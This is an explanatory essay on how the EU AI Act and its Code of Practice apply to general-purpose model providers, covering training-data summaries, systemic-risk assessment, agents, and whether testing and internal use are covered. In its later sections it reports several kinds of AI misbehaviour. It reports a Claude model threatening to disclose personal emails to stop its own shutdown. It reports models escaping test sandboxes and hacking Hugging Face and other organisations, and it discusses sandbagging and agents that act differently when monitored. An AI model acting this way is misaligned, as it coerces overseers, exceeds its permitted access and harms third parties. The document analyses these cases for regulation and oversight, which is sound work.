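Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. The AI Office can deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

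Providers of qualifying open-source models don't need an EU representative unless the model carries systemic risk. The Apertus developers therefore don't need one, even though they are based in Switzerland, outside the EU. OpenAI has no representative because it lists its Irish subsidiary as the provider of GPT-6 Astra.

### How many providers have published summaries

The public summary is the only requirement that outsiders can check for compliance, and leading developers largely ignored it for the first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that both companies published only brief descriptions of their training data.

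For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They scored each document against up to 242 criteria. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model received 33% and 25%.

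Large developers published their summaries shortly before the Commission could begin issuing fines. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, and its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the 39 summaries it assessed named the websites crawled. Mondaq reported that the Commission later sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary.

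By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Both counts had roughly doubled since August, so the proportion of missing summaries had hardly changed. These figures are approximate because one summary can cover several models, the list of models without one is preliminary, and some of the 80 summaries describe old Microsoft models that did not need one until August 2027.

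Of the 64 summaries graded by then, none from the six large developers in the January search scored above C+. Small European developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France received some of the best grades. But a good grade does not always mean that a company disclosed much. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires little detail about licensed data.

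### Whether the summary serves rightsholders, and at what cost

Rightsholders complain that the summary is too coarse to act on. A photographer whose small website falls outside the top 10% of domains won't find it on the list, even if the provider completes the template correctly. The size bands also reveal little. Maynard compared the published summaries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters.

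The Commission answers that the Act calls for a summary, not a catalogue of works, and that rightsholders can seek further information through the courts. That is a fair reading of the law, but it leaves rightsholders to start a dispute before they know whether they have a case. In February 2026, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee argued that opt-out systems lacked the transparency needed to enforce them, as Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright* reported.

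The Commission has since acknowledged problems with putting these duties into practice. Its consultation on copyright, open until 3 November 2026, included independent audits and a presumption that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise, as options rather than proposals, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). Enforcing the existing template would by itself help larger publishers, since most of them would check the missing domain lists first.

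The opposite complaint is that the paperwork burdens small developers. The template lets small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, and the open-source exemption removes two of the four duties for many of them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, add that small teams have produced good summaries without being overburdened, so well-funded laboratories can too. That is persuasive about the laboratories but less so about small companies in general, because the teams in their sample had chosen to publish early and several worked mainly with open or licensed data. A small company that scraped widely and kept poor records would have much more to reconstruct.

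## What developers of the most capable models must do about systemic risk

A developer whose model carries systemic risk has the duties of every other provider, and four more under Article 55. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page requires it to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
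- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of such models;
- keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

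The Act sets out the four duties in about 120 words. The lawmakers did not name a test, set a number of days for reporting an incident or specify what kind of attacker the security must withstand. They also did not set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a legal commentary on this part of the Act, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation.

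The law's loose wording has some advantages, since models would probably have outgrown any test that lawmakers named in 2024, but it leaves unclear how much testing is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the four duties into a procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments, which a company promises to follow when it signs.

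### Planning and training

A hypothetical company has signed the chapter and is planning its first model above 10^25 FLOP. On 11 January 2027 it notifies the Commission that the training run will cross the threshold. It hopes to release the model on 1 September.

The company first needs a safety framework. Its management must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification, which means by 8 February, and at least two weeks before release. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

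Several developers had frameworks long before the Code, but a signatory's framework must meet the Code's requirements. The company has to set out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will need as the model's capabilities grow. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and disclose whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in the decision to go ahead. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might look like. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Code, but warns that the example may not fully comply with it.

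The framework also has to assign responsibility for risk. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that they presume to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their own departments create. At least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors them. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks the whole arrangement for the board. Small companies can use individuals instead of committees.

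While the model trains, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it has defined in advance. For example, it might run an automated set of hacking exercises each time the computation used for training doubles. These tests need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. If a result is worrying, the company has to look more closely and may have to bring forward the full assessment, which it must otherwise complete before release.

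### Identifying the risks

The full assessment starts with a list of risks, four of which every signatory must include. The first is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for an amateur to obtain a weapon. The second is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

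The company must look for other systemic risks too. It works through the areas named in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole, and considers examples such as damage to public mental health, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic only if it meets the whole definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. This excludes many ordinary faults, such as occasional invented legal citations, which can do harm but also occur in much weaker models.

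For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and then attacking dozens of hospitals at once.

### Testing and estimating

The company then breaks each scenario into steps. To attack the hospitals, the criminals would have to get around the model's refusals, find a flaw, write code that exploits it and spread that code without detection. This exercise, called risk modelling, shows which abilities the company needs to test. The company also draws on evidence that isn't specific to the model, such as records of past incidents, interviews with experts and the abilities of models already on sale.

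Testers may use methods such as question sets, simulated tasks and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The evaluations must include some open-ended testing, because fixed tests miss abilities that nobody expected.

Most of the detailed requirements are meant to keep tests from underestimating a model's abilities. Testers have to draw out those abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, if necessary by training the model further or giving it tools. They must guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model knows the answer. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough time for most evaluations.

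Finally, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may give a range of probabilities, but a word such as "moderate" also meets the requirement.

### When outsiders must test the model

Unless one of the Code's two exceptions applies, independent external evaluators must also test the model. They must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company, and the company must give them the access, time and other resources they need.

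One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose that in November 2027 the imagined company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its model. The large model has already had the full assessment, and the AI Office has received the report on it. If the small one scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different risk scenario and has no known feature that would increase the risk, the company can skip external evaluation. It must make this comparison separately for each risk, so the small model might qualify for the exception on biological weapons but not on hacking.

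The other exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators despite starting to look early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then proceed without them, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty to add. That omission could matter a lot if only a few groups can test for a given risk and all of them are busy.

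### Deciding whether to go ahead

The company decides whether each risk is acceptable using tiers it defined in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

In the imagined company's framework, a model reaches the first cyber tier if it can exploit known flaws without help, and the second if it can find unknown flaws and use them to break into a well-defended network. Based on its own tests, the company places the model in the first tier. The external evaluators, using better tools, get the model most of the way into a well-defended network.

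Here the company must apply a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the tests missed something, the model will improve after the assessment, or someone will get round the safeguards. It decides to treat the model as if it had reached the second tier, for which its framework requires stronger safeguards than the company has in place.

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as delaying the release, restricting who can use the model or, if the model is already on sale, withdrawing it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The imagined company adds a filter that blocks requests for attack code, limits the model's most advanced hacking functions to vetted customers, and tests again. This time it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

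### Safety and security measures

Signatories can choose their safety measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, or releasing it to a few users first. The measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, and signatories must test whether they do.

The security rules are more concrete. The company must define a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with extensive attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, infiltrators and the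 AI models themselves, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company's storage.

The drafters did not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if they count as "other expected threat actors". For a frontier model, it would be hard to argue that they are not expected.

An appendix lists specific measures for meeting the goal. The company keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypts them in storage and transit, reviews who has access to them at least every six months, and runs background checks on those staff. It may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

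### The report to the AI Office

By 1 September, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains the evaluation results, the external evaluators' reports if available, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and a high-level account of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For every relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

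If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 September in this case. If it does, it must supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

The company doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. The AI Office receives the report at about the time of release, so any objection will normally come afterward. The public learns less than the AI Office, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details.

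### The first year on the market

After release, the company has to keep watching how the model behaves and how people use it. It can collect complaints, pay people who find faults, or search public forums for signs of misuse.

The company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate legally against evaluators who follow a few basic rules, such as not misusing personal data, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms are generous for the software industry, where researchers who probe a product without permission often risk a lawsuit. The terms don't apply to a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

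The company must update its Model Report whenever something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. Suppose that in January 2028 it wants to let the model operate a computer by itself, which materially increases what the model can do. The company must complete a new assessment and update the report before customers get the new function. Even without such a change, it must normally send the AI Office an update every six months for its most capable models, so the first is due by 1 March 2028. The company can skip this update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

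The company must assess the framework itself by 1 September 2028. It records any time it failed to follow its own rules, and why, and considers whether those rules will suit the models it expects to build over the following year. The company may have to do this review much earlier if there is a serious incident or a near miss.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The chapter replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with a number of days, which depends on the harm.

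| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

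The time limit runs from the moment the company learns of its model's involvement. Indirect involvement counts, and so does a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The limit is twice as long for a death as for an intrusion. One possible reason is that an intrusion can still be spreading to other victims when the company discovers it.

If the company learns on Monday, 6 March 2028 that an agent running on its model has broken into another firm's servers, it must report the incident by Saturday, 11 March. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues write that reporting an incident is not an admission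 of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission says that it and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, so they know roughly what officials will look for. Signing may also reduce a fine, according to Orrick's law firm summary *EU Commission* (2025).

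A company gets these benefits only for the chapters that it signs, and it may withdraw its signature at any time.

A company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's, so even a company that rejects the Code may have to study it in detail. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Companies may reasonably wonder how voluntary the Code is, since these demands make refusing to sign burdensome, even though they are not a penalty for it.

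Signing the Code does not, however, give a company a safe harbour (a legal guarantee that authorities will treat it as compliant). The drafters state at the beginning of the chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) wrongly states that compliance with the Code does too, while Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) correctly states that it does not.

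In a dispute, the Commission could still find that a company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk even if it had followed every measure in the Code. A signatory that sends an incident report on the seventh day instead of the fifth has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 only if seven days was an undue delay. The Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations.

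For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith and offered to help them.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The central step of the procedure is for the company to judge its own model against a limit that it wrote itself. The Code requires the limit to be measurable and the company to justify it, but does not set one. Two companies could therefore choose different limits and both claim to follow the Code. One might refuse to release any model that can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous pathogen, while the other might accept the same ability as long as the model refuses most such requests.

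Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act's reliance on self-regulation, which gives providers broad discretion and industry a large role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on providers. Companies also have a commercial incentive to set lax limits, because a strict limit can prevent a product launch, whereas much of the harm from a lax one would fall on other people. The rule that one tier must lie above the model's current level does little to prevent this, because a company whose model reaches the top tier can add a higher one. It has to record the change, give its reasons and inform the AI Office, but it does not need the Office's consent.

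The best argument for leaving the limits open is that nobody yet knows how to set them well. The drafters came close to making this argument in a recital, which calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and encourages companies to improve on existing ones. A limit set in 2025 might depend on a test that every new model now passes, or might measure the wrong ability. Companies would then have a reason to satisfy the test instead of looking for the danger.

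The drafters probably had less freedom than their critics assume. When they finished, they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, without saying what these were. One was probably the Commission's insistence that the Code does not extend the Act's obligations. Article 55 contains no ceiling on risk, so a ceiling in the Code would have invited the objection that experts were making law.

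The argument that it is too early to set limits is much stronger for some risks than for others. Researchers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping human control, so a numerical limit would mean little. For biological weapons, the Code could already set a rough limit in words. It could rule out the general release of any model that can take an untrained person through the production of a known pathogen, unless outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. This would leave the choice of tests open but prevent a company from moving the limit when a launch was at stake.

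Even now, companies are not completely free to set their own limits. The AI Office sees the unredacted frameworks of all signatories, so it can tell when one company's limits are far looser than the rest. It could also treat a very lax limit as a failure to mitigate risk under Article 55, though it would then have to defend its reading of a vague provision, possibly in court. Revising the Code would be easier. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027, and the Office could use the frameworks it has collected to propose minimum tiers. Signatories could reject the new text, since the Commission can only invite them to sign it.

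### Checking what companies report

A strict limit is of little use if the company misreports where its model stands. In November 2026, three civil society groups wrote to the EU's heads of government about this problem, with support from researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One of the groups was The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati also work, so the letter and their article are not entirely independent criticisms.

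At least some of the evidence can be checked. External evaluators write their own reports and control their publication. The AI Office can ask for many more samples than the five in the Model Report, and a company that faked them would also have to deceive its own staff. The company must also keep records of its main decisions about risk.

All these records are limited to tests that someone chose to run. If a company asks its model easy questions, a random sample will show the model doing nothing dangerous. To discover that the questions were too easy, the AI Office needs people who can design and run harder ones. In their 2025 statement, the drafters called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people who know what a report leaves out.

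Honest companies can also misjudge their models. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently at other times. The Code addresses this by requiring developers to guard against sandbagging, but it can't supply a method that works. The Commission evidently takes the problem seriously. When it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

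### Whether rules for models fit AI agents

The Act's drafters had in mind a model that a company tests, describes and releases. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. It may use a browser, send emails or spend money. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a product has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards and that each company's responsibility is easy to identify. These assumptions hold less well for agents.

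They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Months later, an improved version did much better there, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its results in Anthropic's office were a poor guide to how it would do at the newspaper.

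Article 55 does not apply to a badly run vending machine, because that is not a systemic risk. Another experiment in the article is closer to one. Anthropic gave Claude access to the emails of a simulated company, and Claude learned from them that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to disclose unrelated personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. This kind of resistance falls under loss of control, which every signatory has to assess.

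The Code deals with agents better than the brief wording of Article 55 suggests. Samwald and colleagues list autonomous operation, long-term planning, tool use and collusion with other models among the sources of risk. Companies must test a model with the tools and surrounding software it is likely to be used with. If they sell an agent themselves, they must monitor the model as part of that product. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that these provisions closely match the problems agents pose.

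Their criticism is stronger when one company develops the model and another builds the agent. A bank might connect the model to its payment system, give it permissions that no tester considered and let it negotiate with agents from other suppliers. The developer is supposed to update its Model Report if new uses like this materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, but it may never hear about them. The bank knows what the agent can access but can't retrain the model or inspect how it works.

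The Act's rules for high-risk systems could cover some of this gap. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough. But the duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027. Under the 2026 amendment, if a customer turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help by sharing documentation and known faults and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system in that way. Cautious providers will presumably say so in their terms.

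Reporting is also slow compared with how fast agents can act. The AI Office receives a Model Report at release and then normally every six months, and even the shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days, while an agent can break into a network in an afternoon. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. Uuk cites a warning by Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, that incidents like the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. Reports can help the AI Office understand such an attack and prevent a similar one, but it is up to whoever runs an agent to stop it once it is acting. The Code mentions incident monitoring tools for agents only as an example of a safeguard a company might choose.

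## Whether the Act reaches models in testing and internal use

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the EU market. Developers test their models before that point, and many also use them for their own work. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Lawyers and Commission officials disagree about whether the Act applied to those tests.

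### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they reached the internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while other accounts give 11 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack.

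Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The following week OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face* reported. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was an unnamed, unreleased model. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* added that the public version of Sol has protections against misuse that the copy under test lacked.

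Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet. The Anadolu Agency identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dated the earliest tests to April. The internal model was presumably not on the market. Whether the other two were on the market at the time depends on whether each test took place before or after the model's release.

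OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office sent both formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The answer may affect other companies, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico.

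### The texts

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service. It applies to providers of general-purpose models only if they place the model on the market.

A company can put a system into service without having any customers, because Article 3(11) defines the term to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Placing on the market, by contrast, means supplying something to the EU market for the first time, for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the provider charges nothing.

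Article 2 also contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) includes a similar exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model.

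Parts of Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, favour each side. It confirms that the duties for models apply once the provider has placed the model on the market. But if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as on the market. The duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to any product or service it offers others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

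Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life cycle, from the main training run onwards. The Code of Practice also commits signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, before the model is on the market.

These statements don't necessarily conflict with the view that the Act applies only to models placed on the market. A company that releases a model in September must have assessed its risks by then, so it has to do the work in spring and summer. On this view, the law covers that earlier work only because the model was released, and a company that abandoned the model in August would never have owed the assessment.

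### The argument that testing is exempt

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The duties for a general-purpose model begin when the provider places it on the EU market.
2. A model that only the developer's own testers can use is not on the market.
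3. Article 2(8) excludes tests before release, and the exception for real-world conditions covers only trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory.
4. An escape changes none of this, because a developer does not supply a model to the market by losing control of it.

If all four hold, nothing an unreleased model does during a test can put its developer in breach of the Act's model duties. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and civil liability, might still apply.

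The premise about real-world conditions is fairly safe. The Act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned for these models to attack Hugging Face. The premise about when the duties begin is weaker, because Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission of a model months before release. That makes little sense if the Act does not apply to a model until it is on sale. Defenders of the exemption can answer that notification is an administrative step, and that lawmakers would have written a clearer rule if they had wanted to regulate experiments.

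Article 2(8) excludes from the Act only activity before a model's release, so it does not cover OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

### The Commission's two answers

A Commission official gave a different view in October 2026, according to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

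On this reading, contained tests are exempt, but an escape can affect whether the exemption applies. This is sensible because lawmakers usually exempt experiments on the expectation that experimenters will keep the consequences inside the laboratory, and a test that damages someone else's servers doesn't meet that expectation.

The Act's wording offers less support for the official's reading. Article 2 contains no rule that a model enters the Act's scope by affecting the market. The official's reading treats affecting the market as equivalent to supplying the model to it, but the definitions are about supply. The Commission might rely instead on the exception for tests in real-world conditions, but it would have to extend a term meant for planned trials to cover an accident.

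If the duties begin only when a model escapes, they also come too late to prevent the harm. The developer can still report the incident and try to limit the damage, but it can no longer assess the risk beforehand or build a better test environment.

The official's reading also requires an effect in the EU. Hugging Face is an American platform, though European companies use it. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission evidently had not settled that question when it sent its requests, even though the official described Hugging Face as a clear case.

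Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. On this alternative theory, the breach is what the company failed to do before the escape, and the model's behaviour afterwards is only evidence of it.

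Article 55 gives some support to the view that the Act's duties begin before release, because the systemic risks it covers include those that stem from a model's "development". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that experts saw both risks in the Hugging Face attack.

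The requests also fit this theory. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The quality of a test environment matters a great deal to a case about risk assessment.

A provider could argue that "development" in Article 55 must mean developing a model the Act covers. If a model used only for research and prototyping falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, its provider has no Article 55 duties for it. This argument holds for a model the company never releases, but it is weaker for one that goes on sale a few months after the test. It fails for Sol, so the Commission can bring a case about risk assessment against OpenAI without settling when the duties begin for unreleased models.

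The duty to report serious incidents depends on the same questions. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident must be reported could depend partly on whether it involved a released model. If the unnamed model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

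Besides the doubt about scope, the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article says OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

### Models that a developer uses for its own work

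Besides testing a model before release, a developer's employees may use it to write software, review contracts or help design the next model. The developer may never sell it. Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. His paper, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, is the most detailed analysis of whether the Act covers such use. He wrote it for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception and other dangerous behaviour.

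Pistillo considers internal deployment an open question but concludes that the Act covers most of it. His main argument about general-purpose models is that using one internally involves putting a system into service. Employees can do little with bare weights, so the developer builds the model into a system with an interface, tools and permissions. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a model built into a system that the provider has put into service counts as being on the market, so the duties for models apply even though the model has no customers.

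Pistillo makes a second argument, which he considers less persuasive. A company that uses a model in its business arguably uses it "in the course of a commercial activity", so internal use could amount to placing the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines offer some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading may leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

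On his reading, the research exclusions barely change this result. Article 2(8) applies only before deployment, whether internal or external, so it ends when employees start using the system for their work. Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it covers only models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exclusion in Article 2(8).

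The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which treats scientific research as work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up a production process as product-oriented research. Applied to AI, this distinction would class training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it, or working out how a model's internal computations produce its answers, as scientific research. Finding ways to get more training out of the same chips would be product-oriented.

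The analogy is useful but loose, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work. A new training method may also begin as a scientific question and end up in the next product.

A more serious objection to his conclusion comes from the wording of Article 2(1). In a single sentence, lawmakers applied the Act to providers that put systems into service but left those words out for models, and the natural inference is that they did so on purpose. Pistillo acknowledges that, on the surface, this provision, Article 3(63) and parts of Recital 97 "seem to leave no doubt".

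His answer to the objection relies on Recital 97, and EU courts do not let a recital override an article. He applies this rule himself when he rejects a broad research exemption based on Recital 109. He replies that the Court of Justice also lets a recital "cast light on" the meaning of an article. The dispute is therefore whether Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means or adds a new way for a model to come under the Act, which a recital may not do.

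Opponents of Pistillo's reading have the stronger argument about Article 2(1), but they have trouble explaining the rest of Recital 97. It exempts internal processes that are not essential to a product, which suggests that some internal use does count, since lawmakers would otherwise have had no reason to include the exemption. The exemption also counts against Pistillo's broadest conclusion, because it would cover very little if every model in an internal system were on the market. He discusses it only in a footnote.

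The recital best supports a middle position, in which internal use brings a model under the Act when a product or service for others depends on that use or when it affects people's rights. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This may bring them under the Act even when neither condition is met, though a developer could answer that no obligation is "relevant" until the model is on the market.

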